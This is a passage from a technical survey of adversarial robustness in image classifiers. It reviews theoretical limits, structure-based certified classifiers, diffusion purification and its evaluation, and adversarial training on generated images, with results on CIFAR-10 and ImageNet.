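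Their theorem gives upper bounds on the perturbation an attacker needs as the gap g between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows. If the total offset stays fixed, the ℓ2 bound for off-manifold attacks levels off, but the ℓ∞ bound shrinks as √(log g / g), because the attacker can spread the same total change over more values. By this formula, enlarging images from 64×64 to 320×320 would reduce the ℓ∞ bound by a factor of about 4.4. The theorem's conditions appear to require thousands of intrinsic dimensions even for two clusters, but Haldar and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 has only 9 to 32, depending on the method. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about images than the theorem is.

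Haldar and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from adding a plain grey border to MNIST digits. A classifier that ignores the border is exactly as robust as before, so the border can't lower the limit on robustness. Yet the trained networks became easier to fool as the border grew, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Haldar and colleagues also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed between 64×64 and 320×320, but the networks became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. As with the seed photographs, a classifier could have shrunk the larger pictures first, so their geometry didn't make this loss unavoidable.

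With exact knowledge of the manifold, a classifier could replace each input with the nearest natural picture, which would remove the off-manifold weakness. Adversarial training addresses the same weakness without that knowledge. Haldar and colleagues point out that the perturbed training pictures fill a small ball around each original, so together they vary in every direction and training can correct every weight.

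### Counting only on-manifold attacks

Some errors on the manifold may remain after off-manifold errors are gone. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested how these remaining errors relate to ordinary accuracy. They generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them, so they knew the manifold exactly. An ordinary PGD attack altered pixels, while an on-manifold attack altered only the settings that generate the letter. They required an on-manifold adversarial example to keep its true label, since a large enough change can turn one letter into another.

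As the number of training pictures rose from 250 to 40,000, the networks made fewer errors on new pictures and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often regardless of the number of training pictures, except on adversarially trained networks. The pattern was similar on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where Stutz and colleagues had only a rough approximation of the manifold. They concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, the ability to label new pictures correctly.

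They also found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at a right angle, but a random perturbation would too. For a fixed letter and font, the pictures vary in only about six ways, while pixel space has 784 dimensions, so a random perturbation would have 99.6% of its length perpendicular to the manifold. The different effects of extra training data are therefore better evidence that the two kinds of attack exploit different errors.

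Counting only on-manifold attacks, on the grounds that off-manifold images never occur naturally, changes the set of allowed perturbations and can therefore change the limit on robust accuracy. In the earlier example of four cat and dog images on a line, one conflicting pair limited robust accuracy to 75%. If those four images were the only natural inputs, an on-manifold attacker couldn't turn any of them into another, and the limit would rise to 100%.

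Zhang and colleagues proved that, under the error-region definition, the limit for F_α is the same for both attackers, but a particular network's measured robustness can still differ enormously between them. The linear classifier with 2,972 uncorrected weights could resist every on-manifold attack and fail on every picture when the attacker may alter the grey values. The budget in the font experiment also applied to the generator's settings instead of the pixels, so a successful on-manifold attack could change the picture quite a lot. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) also separates how much natural data is vulnerable from whether a given attack can reach an error through the surrounding space. An attacker who controls the pixels has no reason to stay on the manifold, so on-manifold robustness can't replace the usual measure.

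### Too few examples

Adversarial training corrects off-manifold weights, but on CIFAR-10 much of the robustness it produces does not carry over to new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that, under attack, correctly classified nearly all the training images but only 47% of new ones. On MNIST, the two accuracies were close.

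They explained such gaps with two Gaussian clouds centred at θ and −θ. In the following example, each input has 3,072 values, each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 4. The learner reverses the sign of every example from the second class, then uses the average of all the examples as the weights of a linear classifier.

A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 3,072 products, so it mislabels fewer than 0.1% of new inputs. But an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise makes that sum much larger. At a budget of 0.5, the classifier learned from one example fails on about 98% of inputs. With five examples it fails on about 12%, and with ten on about 0.2%. A classifier that used θ itself would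 almost never fail.

Schmidt and colleagues proved a general version in which the noise grows in proportion to n^(1/4). One example then gives an ordinary error of at most 1% in any number of dimensions. For robust error that low, the learner needs on the order of

ε² × √n

examples, for budgets between about n^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Quadrupling the number of pixel values doubles the requirement. No learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√n/log n examples, the expected robust error of any method is close to 1/2, which a classifier could achieve by always giving the same answer. The reason is that a few examples leave the learner very unsure of θ. Its best estimate of each class centre then lies within ε of the origin in every coordinate, so the attacker can shift both classes until, given what the learner knows, they look the same.

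Knowing more about the structure can remove this barrier. Suppose the learner in the example knew a 30-dimensional subspace that contained θ. Projecting its single example onto that subspace would remove about 99% of the noise, measured by squared length. One example would then be enough, even at a budget of 0.5.

Schmidt and colleagues also consider a case where every value is either 1 or −1 and each class is a noisy copy of a fixed pattern. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 undoes every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is enough. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to be robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are not concentrated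 near two extremes.

The amount of data needed to train a robust classifier on photographs is unclear. Xiong and colleagues report that robust learning generally takes more examples than ordinary learning, and even more in higher dimensions. They add that most of the proofs use simple artificial distributions. In the font experiment, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many pictures as ordinary training to reach the same clean accuracy.

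Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a robust classifier exists and a generator network can closely approximate each class, the number of examples needed is at most on the order of the generator's number of weights times its number of layers, times a logarithmic factor. This rules out exponential growth with dimension, but it doesn't show that 50,000 photographs are enough. For a generator with a million weights and ten layers, the bound exceeds ten million before constants. A learner that already had an accurate generator for each class could produce as many labelled examples as it needed.

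### Too much computation

The bound on the number of examples assumes that the learner can search through enormously many candidate classifiers. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that such a search can solve with a modest number of examples, but that no efficient method of a very common kind can.

The task uses two distributions on a line, A and B. Each looks like a comb, with the teeth of A falling in the gaps of B, but both match a bell curve in mean, variance and many higher moments. In a small hidden set of directions in the input space, one class follows A and the other follows B. In all other directions, both classes follow a bell curve. A classifier given the hidden directions can classify an input by counting how many of its coordinates along them fall near the teeth of A and how many near those of B. This classification is robust because changing it requires moving many coordinates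 from one comb to the other.

Without that knowledge, the learner has to find the hidden directions. In principle, a number of examples proportional to n is enough to identify them. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that any method that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many averages, even if they are extremely precise. This class of methods, called the statistical query model, includes the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

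To make ordinary classification easy, they added one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can use this coordinate to separate the classes perfectly, but an attacker who can change the input by more than ρ can erase it, leaving a task that is intractable to learn. A later paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), constructed a task for which some classifier withstands perturbations about as large as the inputs themselves. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier for this task.

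Knowing the data manifold wouldn't help with the comb task, because the data fills the whole space. The learner needs to know which directions determine the label. Bubeck and colleagues left open whether natural images pose a similar problem. The rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017 shows that efficient training can find some robust features, but computational limits could explain part of the remaining gap.

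A milder version of the same problem can occur without intractability. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that a network trained to fit its examples relies first on simple features and neglects robust ones that are more complex. The extra coordinate in the comb task is one such simple feature. Adversarial training makes such a feature useless, but the network must then be large enough to represent the more complex robust features.

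### Networks that are too small

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how many weights a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If a network with p weights fits N noisy labels more closely than the true pattern does, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

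√(N × n / p)

The proof is a counting argument. When the inputs are strongly concentrated, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, so it is very unlikely to match the random noise in N labels. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of a match is about exp(−Nn/L²), ignoring constants. A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about Nn/L².

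For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, keeping L near 1 would take about 154 million weights. If the data had the same overall size but an intrinsic dimension of 30, n would become 30 and the number of weights would fall to about 1.5 million. The learner doesn't need to know the manifold to benefit, because the reduction comes from the data being less concentrated.

These figures leave out constants, which matter a great deal. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version of the law with explicit constants. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, it applies only if the label noise is at least equivalent to flipping 22% of two-class labels at random. At that level of noise, it guarantees only that a network with 1.5 million weights has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 0.01, which rules out nothing of interest. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*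 (2022) extends the law to data that isn't concentrated in the way Bubeck and Sellke assumed. But a large Lipschitz constant shows only that the output changes steeply somewhere, which may be far from most pictures.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that if the classes are well separated, a network with about N × n weights, up to logarithmic factors, can label all N training pictures robustly. But labeling new pictures robustly can require a number of weights that grows exponentially with n, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.

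Their example places points on a grid in all but one dimension. In the last dimension, each point lies a tiny distance above or below 1/2, and its class depends on which side it is on. A flat boundary at 1/2 labels every point correctly, but an attacker can push any point across it. A robust boundary must bend around the points one by one. With five positions along each side, the grid has 25 points when the data has three dimensions and nearly ten million when it has eleven. For some patterns of labels, a robust network needs enough weights to memorise the class of most grid points.

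Low intrinsic dimension reduces this requirement but does not remove it. For data on a manifold with k dimensions, Li and colleagues proved that the necessary number of weights can still grow exponentially with k, and that a number exponential in roughly k log n is always enough. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these bounds barely narrow down the actual requirement. With the separation of 54/255 that Yang and colleagues measured and an intrinsic dimension of 30, the lower bound is below one weight and the upper bound is above 10^86.

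The upper bound also covers only perturbations that stay on the manifold. A network of that size could still fail if an attacker moved an image off the manifold, unless another part of the classifier first moved it back. Even if the manifold were known exactly, the network would still have to represent the boundary between the classes along it, which may be complicated.

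## Classifiers built on the structure of the data

A designer can build a model of the structure of natural images into a classifier, or use one when the classifier runs, rather than rely on training to capture that structure. The model might consist of flat surfaces, boxes, Gaussian distributions or a generative network. Some of these methods come with proofs of robustness, while others have only resisted the attacks tried on them, so their results support different conclusions.

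### Subspaces spanned by training pictures

After proving their localization theorems, Pal and colleagues built a classifier for data in which each class lies near its own low-dimensional linear subspace. A picture in such a subspace is a weighted sum of training pictures from the same class. The classifier looks for a sum that uses only a few of them:

minimise ‖c‖₁ + (λ/2)‖e‖₂², subject to x = Sc + e

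The columns of S are the training pictures, c holds their weights, and e is what remains of the picture x after subtracting the weighted sum of the training pictures. The penalty on ‖c‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, keeps most weights at zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on e.

The same problem has a geometric form. Let K be the set of vectors whose inner product with every training picture is between −1 and 1. K is a solid with flat faces, each of which corresponds to a training picture or its negative. The classifier multiplies x by λ and finds the point of K nearest to the result. It then returns the most common label among the training pictures whose faces contain that point.

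For example, suppose the only training pictures are a cat at (1, 0) and a dog at (0, 1), and λ is 2. K is then the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. A new picture at (0.9, 0.1) is scaled to (1.8, 0.2), and the nearest point of the square is (1, 0.2), on the face that corresponds to the cat. The classifier answers "cat" for this picture and for every other picture whose first coordinate is above 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. The nearest edge of this region is 0.4 away, so no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 0.4 changes the answer. A perturbation of length 10 that moves the picture to (10.9, 0.1) doesn't change it either, because the region has no upper limit on the first coordinate.

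In general, the guaranteed region contains every x′ for which λx′ = f + v, where f is on the same face of K as before and v is a sum of the active training pictures with nonnegative weights. A picture is active if its face or the face of its negative contains the nearest point, and in the second case it enters the sum with a minus sign. Every active picture, with its sign, has an inner product of exactly 1 with f and at most 1 with any other point z of K, so the inner product of z − f with v can't be positive. This means no z is closer to λx′ than f, so f is the point of K nearest to λx′, and the active pictures and the label stay the same.

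Pal and colleagues compared this classifier with randomised smoothing on MNIST digits scaled to length 1, using 10,000 training digits as the columns of S. Smoothing's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at an ℓ2 budget of about 0.06. Under attack, the smoothed network's accuracy fell below 10% at a budget of about 0.4, while the subspace classifier's accuracy stayed at about 97%.

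However, the attacks in this test had to stay inside the subspace classifier's own guaranteed region, where its answer can't change, so its 97% is its accuracy on unaltered digits. The comparison shows that the region contains large perturbations that fool a smoothed network, but it doesn't measure the subspace classifier's robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.4. Pal and colleagues also tuned neither method, and in some of these tests they used a noise level of 0.02, which put smoothing at a disadvantage. Smoothing's certified radius is the noise level times Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, so at that noise level even a 99.9% majority certifies a radius of only 0.062.

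Finding the largest ℓ2 ball inside the region requires checking every corner of a face in about a thousand dimensions, which is impractical. Pal and colleagues therefore also applied smoothing to the subspace classifier to get an ordinary ℓ2 certificate. They tested on CIFAR-10 only after converting its photographs to features from another network, and acknowledged that small pixel changes might change those features a lot. The method gives a better guarantee against some large perturbations of digits, but no guarantee for photographs at the usual pixel budgets.

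### Boxes for attacks on a few pixels

An attacker might instead change a few pixels by any amount, which the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets don't describe well. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) presents Box-NN, a classifier designed for this case. Each class has several boxes, and each box gives every pixel a permitted range. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the classifier returns the label of the nearest box.

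The certificate follows from counting pixels. Suppose a picture has 5 pixels outside the nearest cat box and 31 outside the nearest dog box. Changing one pixel can increase the first distance by at most 1 and reduce the second by at most 1, so it narrows the gap of 26 by at most 2. Changing 12 or fewer pixels therefore cannot change the picture's label.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam learn the boxes by starting with a small box around each of several randomly selected training pictures, then adjusting the ranges to increase the gaps. Gradient descent cannot use a count of pixels because the count changes only in jumps, so during training they replace it with how far each pixel lies outside its range.

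On MNIST, Box-NN certifies at least half of the test digits against changes to 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST the figures are 22 and 16. The earlier methods show a network different small selections of an image's pixels and take a vote over its answers. These methods certify more images than Box-NN when the attacker may change only a few pixels. Pal and colleagues found boxes hard to learn on more complex datasets, although their theory applies there too.

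That theory includes a new version of the localization theorem, in which a classifier can withstand changes to k of n pixels only if a class lies mostly in a region with a volume of at most C × exp(−k²/n). For 13 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, the exponential factor is 0.81. Since C is at least 1, the volume limit is at least 0.81, which hardly restricts the data. The improvement is a better guarantee for a different set of perturbations, and it comes from a classifier whose shape suits the attack.

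### Gaussian clouds in a pretrained encoder

Neither subspaces nor boxes fit photographs well in pixel space, but a network can map photographs to representations with a simpler structure. Emmanouilidis and colleagues started with FARE-4, an image encoder that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples. They added layers that turn its output into 128 numbers, and trained these layers so that each class forms a separate Gaussian cloud.

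The localization sets are again ellipsoids. In 128 dimensions, an ellipsoid that contains 99% of a Gaussian class extends about 13 standard deviations from the centre. Emmanouilidis and colleagues used Mardia's test, which detects asymmetry and tails that are too heavy or too light, to check that the classes were close to Gaussian. They report that every class of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed.

Each class's score is minus the squared distance from the input to the class's centre, measured in standard deviations, with corrections for the size of the cloud and how common the class is. The certificate depends on m, the gap between the two highest scores. If all clouds have the same shape, the boundary between two classes is flat, and an input's distance to it is m/(2c), where c measures how quickly the gap grows with distance from the boundary. For two equally common round clouds with a standard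 deviation of 1 and centres 5.1 apart, c is 5.1 and an input at one centre has an m of about 26. Its distance to the boundary is therefore 2.55, half the distance between the centres. A longer formula covers clouds of different shapes.

This radius applies to the 128 numbers, but the attacker changes pixels. If the encoder's output moves at most L times as far as the pixels do, dividing the radius by L gives a radius in pixel space. With an L of 5, the radius of 2.55 becomes 0.51. This step weakens the guarantee because Emmanouilidis and colleagues only estimate L near each picture, using a method called CLEVER, which samples gradients and extrapolates to their maximum. The estimate may be too low, which would make the radius too large. Without a proven bound on L, the figures reported as certified are estimates of what could be certified.

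| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Latent mixture | Best comparison in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 45.7% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 31.1% | 42.2% |

Both of the better ImageNet results come from DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise. It takes about 36 minutes per image, while the latent mixture takes under three.

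Emmanouilidis and colleagues also prove that if the true distribution of the 128 numbers differs from the fitted mixture by a relative entropy of κ, certified accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2). A relative entropy of 0.02 could therefore lower it by up to 10 percentage points, and at 2 the bound reaches 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Passing Mardia's test doesn't establish that κ is small, since the test covers only two features of the distribution. The results on test pictures don't depend on κ, because the radius formula follows from the shape of the scores and holds for any input, Gaussian or not, as long as L is correct.

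If the estimates of L are sound, the method greatly improves guaranteed robustness on CIFAR-10 at 0.5. Some of the robustness probably comes from the encoder's earlier adversarial training. Because of the Gaussian structure, calculating the certificate takes little compute.

### Purification

Purification returns an altered picture to the data manifold, which could remove the off-manifold errors that remain after training, but it can't overcome a robustness limit that applies to all classifiers.

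Early purifiers used several kinds of generative model. Defense-GAN, from 2018, searched for the generator output nearest to the input and classified that output instead, as in the proof by Fawzi and colleagues. This helps only if the generator can reproduce natural images accurately and the search finds the nearest one. It also does not correct the classifier's errors on generated images.

Later purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes DiffPure, introduced in 2022, as adding a small amount of noise to an altered picture and then running the diffusion model to remove it. The noise should drown out the attacker's changes, and the model should then restore a natural picture. DiffPure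 needs no adversarial training and works with an existing classifier.

The first tests gave DiffPure a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, similar to the best adversarially trained networks of the time, but later tests gave much lower figures. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, argued that the usual attacks were designed for adversarially trained networks, and that nobody knew whether they were the strongest attacks on a purifier. A purifier is hard to attack partly because it runs the diffusion model dozens of times, and calculating the gradient through all those steps takes a lot of memory. The first tests used an approximate gradient instead. The purifier also adds fresh noise each time, so a perturbation that works once may fail the next time.

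Lee and Kim estimated DiffPure's robust accuracy at 46.84%, using exact gradients averaged over many random draws. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% from a similar test, with a clean accuracy of 90.49%. The figure fell to 16.8% in a later evaluation that let the attacker know the random draw in advance.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found the same pattern at 8/255. Their purifier scored 71.9% under PGD, 59.3% when the attack averaged over random draws, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the draw. They regard only the last figure as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to misleading gradients. Perturbations designed for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, so an attack designed for one draw does little against another.

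Whether 23.7% is the right figure depends on the attacker. If the purifier makes a fresh, unpredictable draw each time, an attacker who knows the draw has an unrealistic advantage. But this attacker can do anything a less informed one can, so the figure for a known draw is roughly a lower bound. The figures near 46% come from attacks, so they are upper bounds. DiffPure's robust accuracy against a single attempt is therefore probably between about 17% and 46%. The lower end is more relevant if the attacker can resubmit the same picture until the purifier makes an unlucky draw.

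Even the lower end is a real gain for an ordinary classifier, which has almost no robust accuracy at this budget. Liu and Wei found that purification increased the ℓ2 distance from the clean picture from about 1.1 to 3.6, and made the picture less like the original on a standard measure of visual similarity. DiffPure's inventors had suggested that purification recovers the clean picture, so they were apparently mistaken about why it works. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation and mostly smooth it.

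Liu and Wei's explanation is that the purifier shrinks differences between pictures. When they fixed the random draw, altered versions of a picture started about 1.0 from their centre and ended about 0.24 from it. The centre also moved, because purification changes even a clean picture, but the versions moved with it. An attack succeeds only if the shrunken cluster still reaches the classifier's boundary. For example, if the classifier changes its answer 0.2 away from the purified clean picture, and the purifier shrinks the attacker's perturbation to a quarter of its size, the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.8 instead of 0.2.

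If this explanation is right, more shrinkage should give more robustness, and this happened in the experiments. With 10 steps of added noise, random perturbations shrank to 55% of their size and robust accuracy for a known draw was 0.1%. With 150 steps, they shrank to 20% and robust accuracy rose to 35.3%. More noise also destroys more of the original picture, which lowers clean accuracy. A closer match between the purified pictures and the overall distribution of natural ones didn't reliably predict greater robustness.

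According to Liu and Wei's analysis, purification shrinks changes to an image mainly in off-manifold directions and leaves on-manifold changes largely intact. It therefore uses the structure of images to address the weakness that low intrinsic dimension creates. It can't correct a classifier that is wrong about natural-looking pictures, and its random draw may turn a clean picture into one that the classifier gets wrong.

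Researchers now test purifiers more strictly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that the standard version of AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, and uses exact gradients instead. *NADD* (2026) averages each attack step over 20 random draws. It also criticises an earlier purifier for hiding its gradients, which an attacker who knows the network could get around. These tests require a lot of computation, and *Keep It Real* (2025) names the computation needed by the defences themselves as a major drawback.

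Simple purifiers do worse when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read images of web shops. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker unaware of it and 8.3% against one who accounted for it. With added noise, accuracy was 39.6% and 12.1%, respectively. The test used only 60 pages, so the confidence intervals are wide, but the drops are much larger than the uncertainty.

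Diffusion purification has raised the attained robustness of ordinary classifiers, but not the best attained robustness on CIFAR-10. DiffPure reaches 46%, far below the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained network, which also uses no randomness that could disrupt an attack.

### Certificates from diffusion models

Diffusion models have been more successful when combined with randomised smoothing. Smoothing needs a classifier that can label very noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do badly, but a diffusion model can remove the noise first. The certificate then depends only on how consistently the noisy copies receive the same label, so it remains valid even if the diffusion model describes natural images poorly. The proof accounts for the randomness, so randomness can't make the classifier seem more robust than it is, apart from a small stated chance of error.

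This approach produced DensePure's 67.0% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a second round of smoothing after purification. They proved that, with high probability, the purified picture lies within a bounded distance of the original. That distance can be larger than the attacker's perturbation, so the proof doesn't conflict with Liu and Wei's measurements.

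Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, used a diffusion model to classify images without a separate classifier. Some diffusion models accept a class label as a hint when they remove noise. To classify a picture, the method adds noise to it, has the model restore it with the hint "cat", and measures the error. It repeats this for every other class, at many noise levels, and picks the class with the smallest weighted error. If all classes are equally common, this approximates choosing the class under which the picture is most probable.

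Averaging over noise makes each class's score change smoothly with the image, and Chen and colleagues proved an upper bound on how fast the score can change. The resulting certificate is weak because it is calculated as if the scores changed at the maximum rate all the way along the attacker's path. Even a completely confident answer is therefore guaranteed safe only up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.39, and the average certified radius was 0.156.

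To do better, they extended the method to noisy pictures and then applied randomised smoothing. The certificate now depends on the classifier's confidence at each picture and has no fixed ceiling. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 with the best earlier results they cite and with those of the latent mixture, which are based on estimated values of L.

| Method | Clean | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 0.75 |
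|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier diffusion method | 87.6% | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% |
| Diffusion classifier | 91.2% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |
| Latent mixture (estimated) | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | not reported |

The diffusion classifier needs no adversarial training and no data beyond its diffusion model's training data. Its main weakness is that it needs a lot of computation, since it must test every class at many noise levels for each of many noisy copies. Chen and colleagues cut the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, partly by ruling out unlikely classes early. A diffusion model can instead generate extra pictures for adversarial training, which adds no computation when the finished classifier runs.

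This is a better guarantee for the standard ℓ2 perturbations, and it also bears on how robust any classifier of this data can be. The 70.7% certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2/255, for which Zhang and Sun's upper bound was 67.49%. Salman and colleagues' smoothed classifier had narrowly exceeded that bound, and the diffusion classifier exceeds it by 3.2 percentage points. Studies of smoothing often certify only a few hundred images, for which chance variation is about two points, so neither result is decisive alone. But two independent certificates above the bound make it more likely that the bound is wrong.

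### Adversarial training with a manifold penalty

Structure can also guide adversarial training. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, studied datasets in which some classes have far fewer training pictures than others. They argue that attacks on the rare classes drift into regions with no natural pictures, so that training on them is wasted. During training, their attacker therefore maximises

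loss − λ × (distance from the class's manifold)

The distance applies to the network's internal features, and a small generator for each class represents the manifold. A separate term spreads the classes out evenly.

The method scored 55.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class has 100 times as many pictures as its rarest. The best alternative scored 52.6%. The test used ordinary ℓ∞ attacks without the manifold penalty, so the higher score is a gain in attained robustness, not just a change in the perturbations considered.

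The evidence that the manifold is responsible is weak. On the corresponding version of CIFAR-100, the manifold penalty alone raised robust accuracy from 25.9% to 27.6%, and spreading out the classes alone raised it to 28.6%. The full method raised it to 34.6%, a gain about twice as large as the two separate gains combined.

The generators may not describe a manifold at all. In the training objective as Xian and colleagues write it, each generator receives a random input and is trained to match the features of a picture drawn from the class at random, independently of that input. The average squared error is lowest when the generator outputs the average of the class's features for every input. A fully trained generator would thus produce a single point, and the penalty would only keep altered pictures close to the class average.

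Their theorem has a similar problem. It states that the ordinary robust loss exceeds the loss in their training objective by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. But a larger λ restricts the attacker more. For a fixed network, this can lower the loss in the training objective but not raise it, and the ordinary robust loss doesn't change. The gap therefore cannot shrink as λ increases.

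## Training on generated images and the limit it approaches

The most productive use of image structure so far changes only the training set, by adding images sampled from a generative model to the data used for adversarial training. This method has produced the most robust networks to date on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255.

### From extra photographs to generated ones

After Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, researchers looked for examples that were easy to collect. Unlabelled photographs are, and an ordinary classifier can guess their labels because it is usually right about unaltered pictures. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) tested how much the missing labels matter. Adding unlabelled pictures to only 4,000 labelled ones from CIFAR-10 gave more than 95% of the improvement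 that adding the same number of labelled pictures would have given.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) used the same idea. RobustBench lists its network at 59.53%, compared with 53.08% for the best network of that year trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) replaced the extra photographs with samples from a generative model that had seen only the original training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated this with a newer diffusion model. RobustBench has results for one network design, WideResNet-70-16, with four kinds of training set:

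| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The comparison is rough because other training details also changed between the rows. Generated pictures gave about the same nine-point gain in robust accuracy as extra photographs, and the better generator added 4.6 points with half as many pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 73.71% with a larger network and 300 million generated pictures.

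### Why the samples help

A generator trained on 50,000 photographs has no information about the world that those photographs lack, so it is odd that its samples help. They help because they are good approximations of images that lie between the photographs, and adversarial training can then correct the network there too.

The guess doesn't have to be very good. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for generated pictures to help, when an ordinary classifier supplies their labels:

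- The ordinary classifier is accurate enough.
- The generator rarely produces pictures that happen to be adversarial examples for that classifier.
- The generator produces realistic pictures often enough.

Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic pictures drawn from a Gaussian distribution improved robustness, so some of the gain comes simply from training at more points in pixel space. The last row of the table suggests that the quality of the pictures also matters. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, trained only on generated pictures, reached 71.7%, more than Wang and colleagues' network, which was also trained on real ones.

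The same images can be used to train certifiably robust networks. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used Wang and colleagues' images and found in a preliminary experiment that a mix of 30% real and 70% generated images worked best. A diffusion model's internal representations may also be useful for training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained classifiers to match these representations, which improved adversarial training on several datasets.

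### The best results now

Bartoldson and colleagues' network is still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June 2026. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust network is the AutoAttack score of a modified version, to which *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation that removes small variations in the network's internal features. This operation also flattens the gradient. When an attack used a smooth approximation of the operation to calculate gradients, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the same kind of attack lowered another MeanSparse network's score from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the original's. The gap between the best trained network and the estimated limits for CIFAR-10 is therefore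 about 1.6 points wider than Bunzel's figure implies.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ImageNet figure comes from the table that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench, which omits a much higher result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web photographs, and it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on shrunken photographs against a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size ones against a three-step attack. Because the photographs were real, the result is evidence for the benefit of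 scale and new data, not of generated images.

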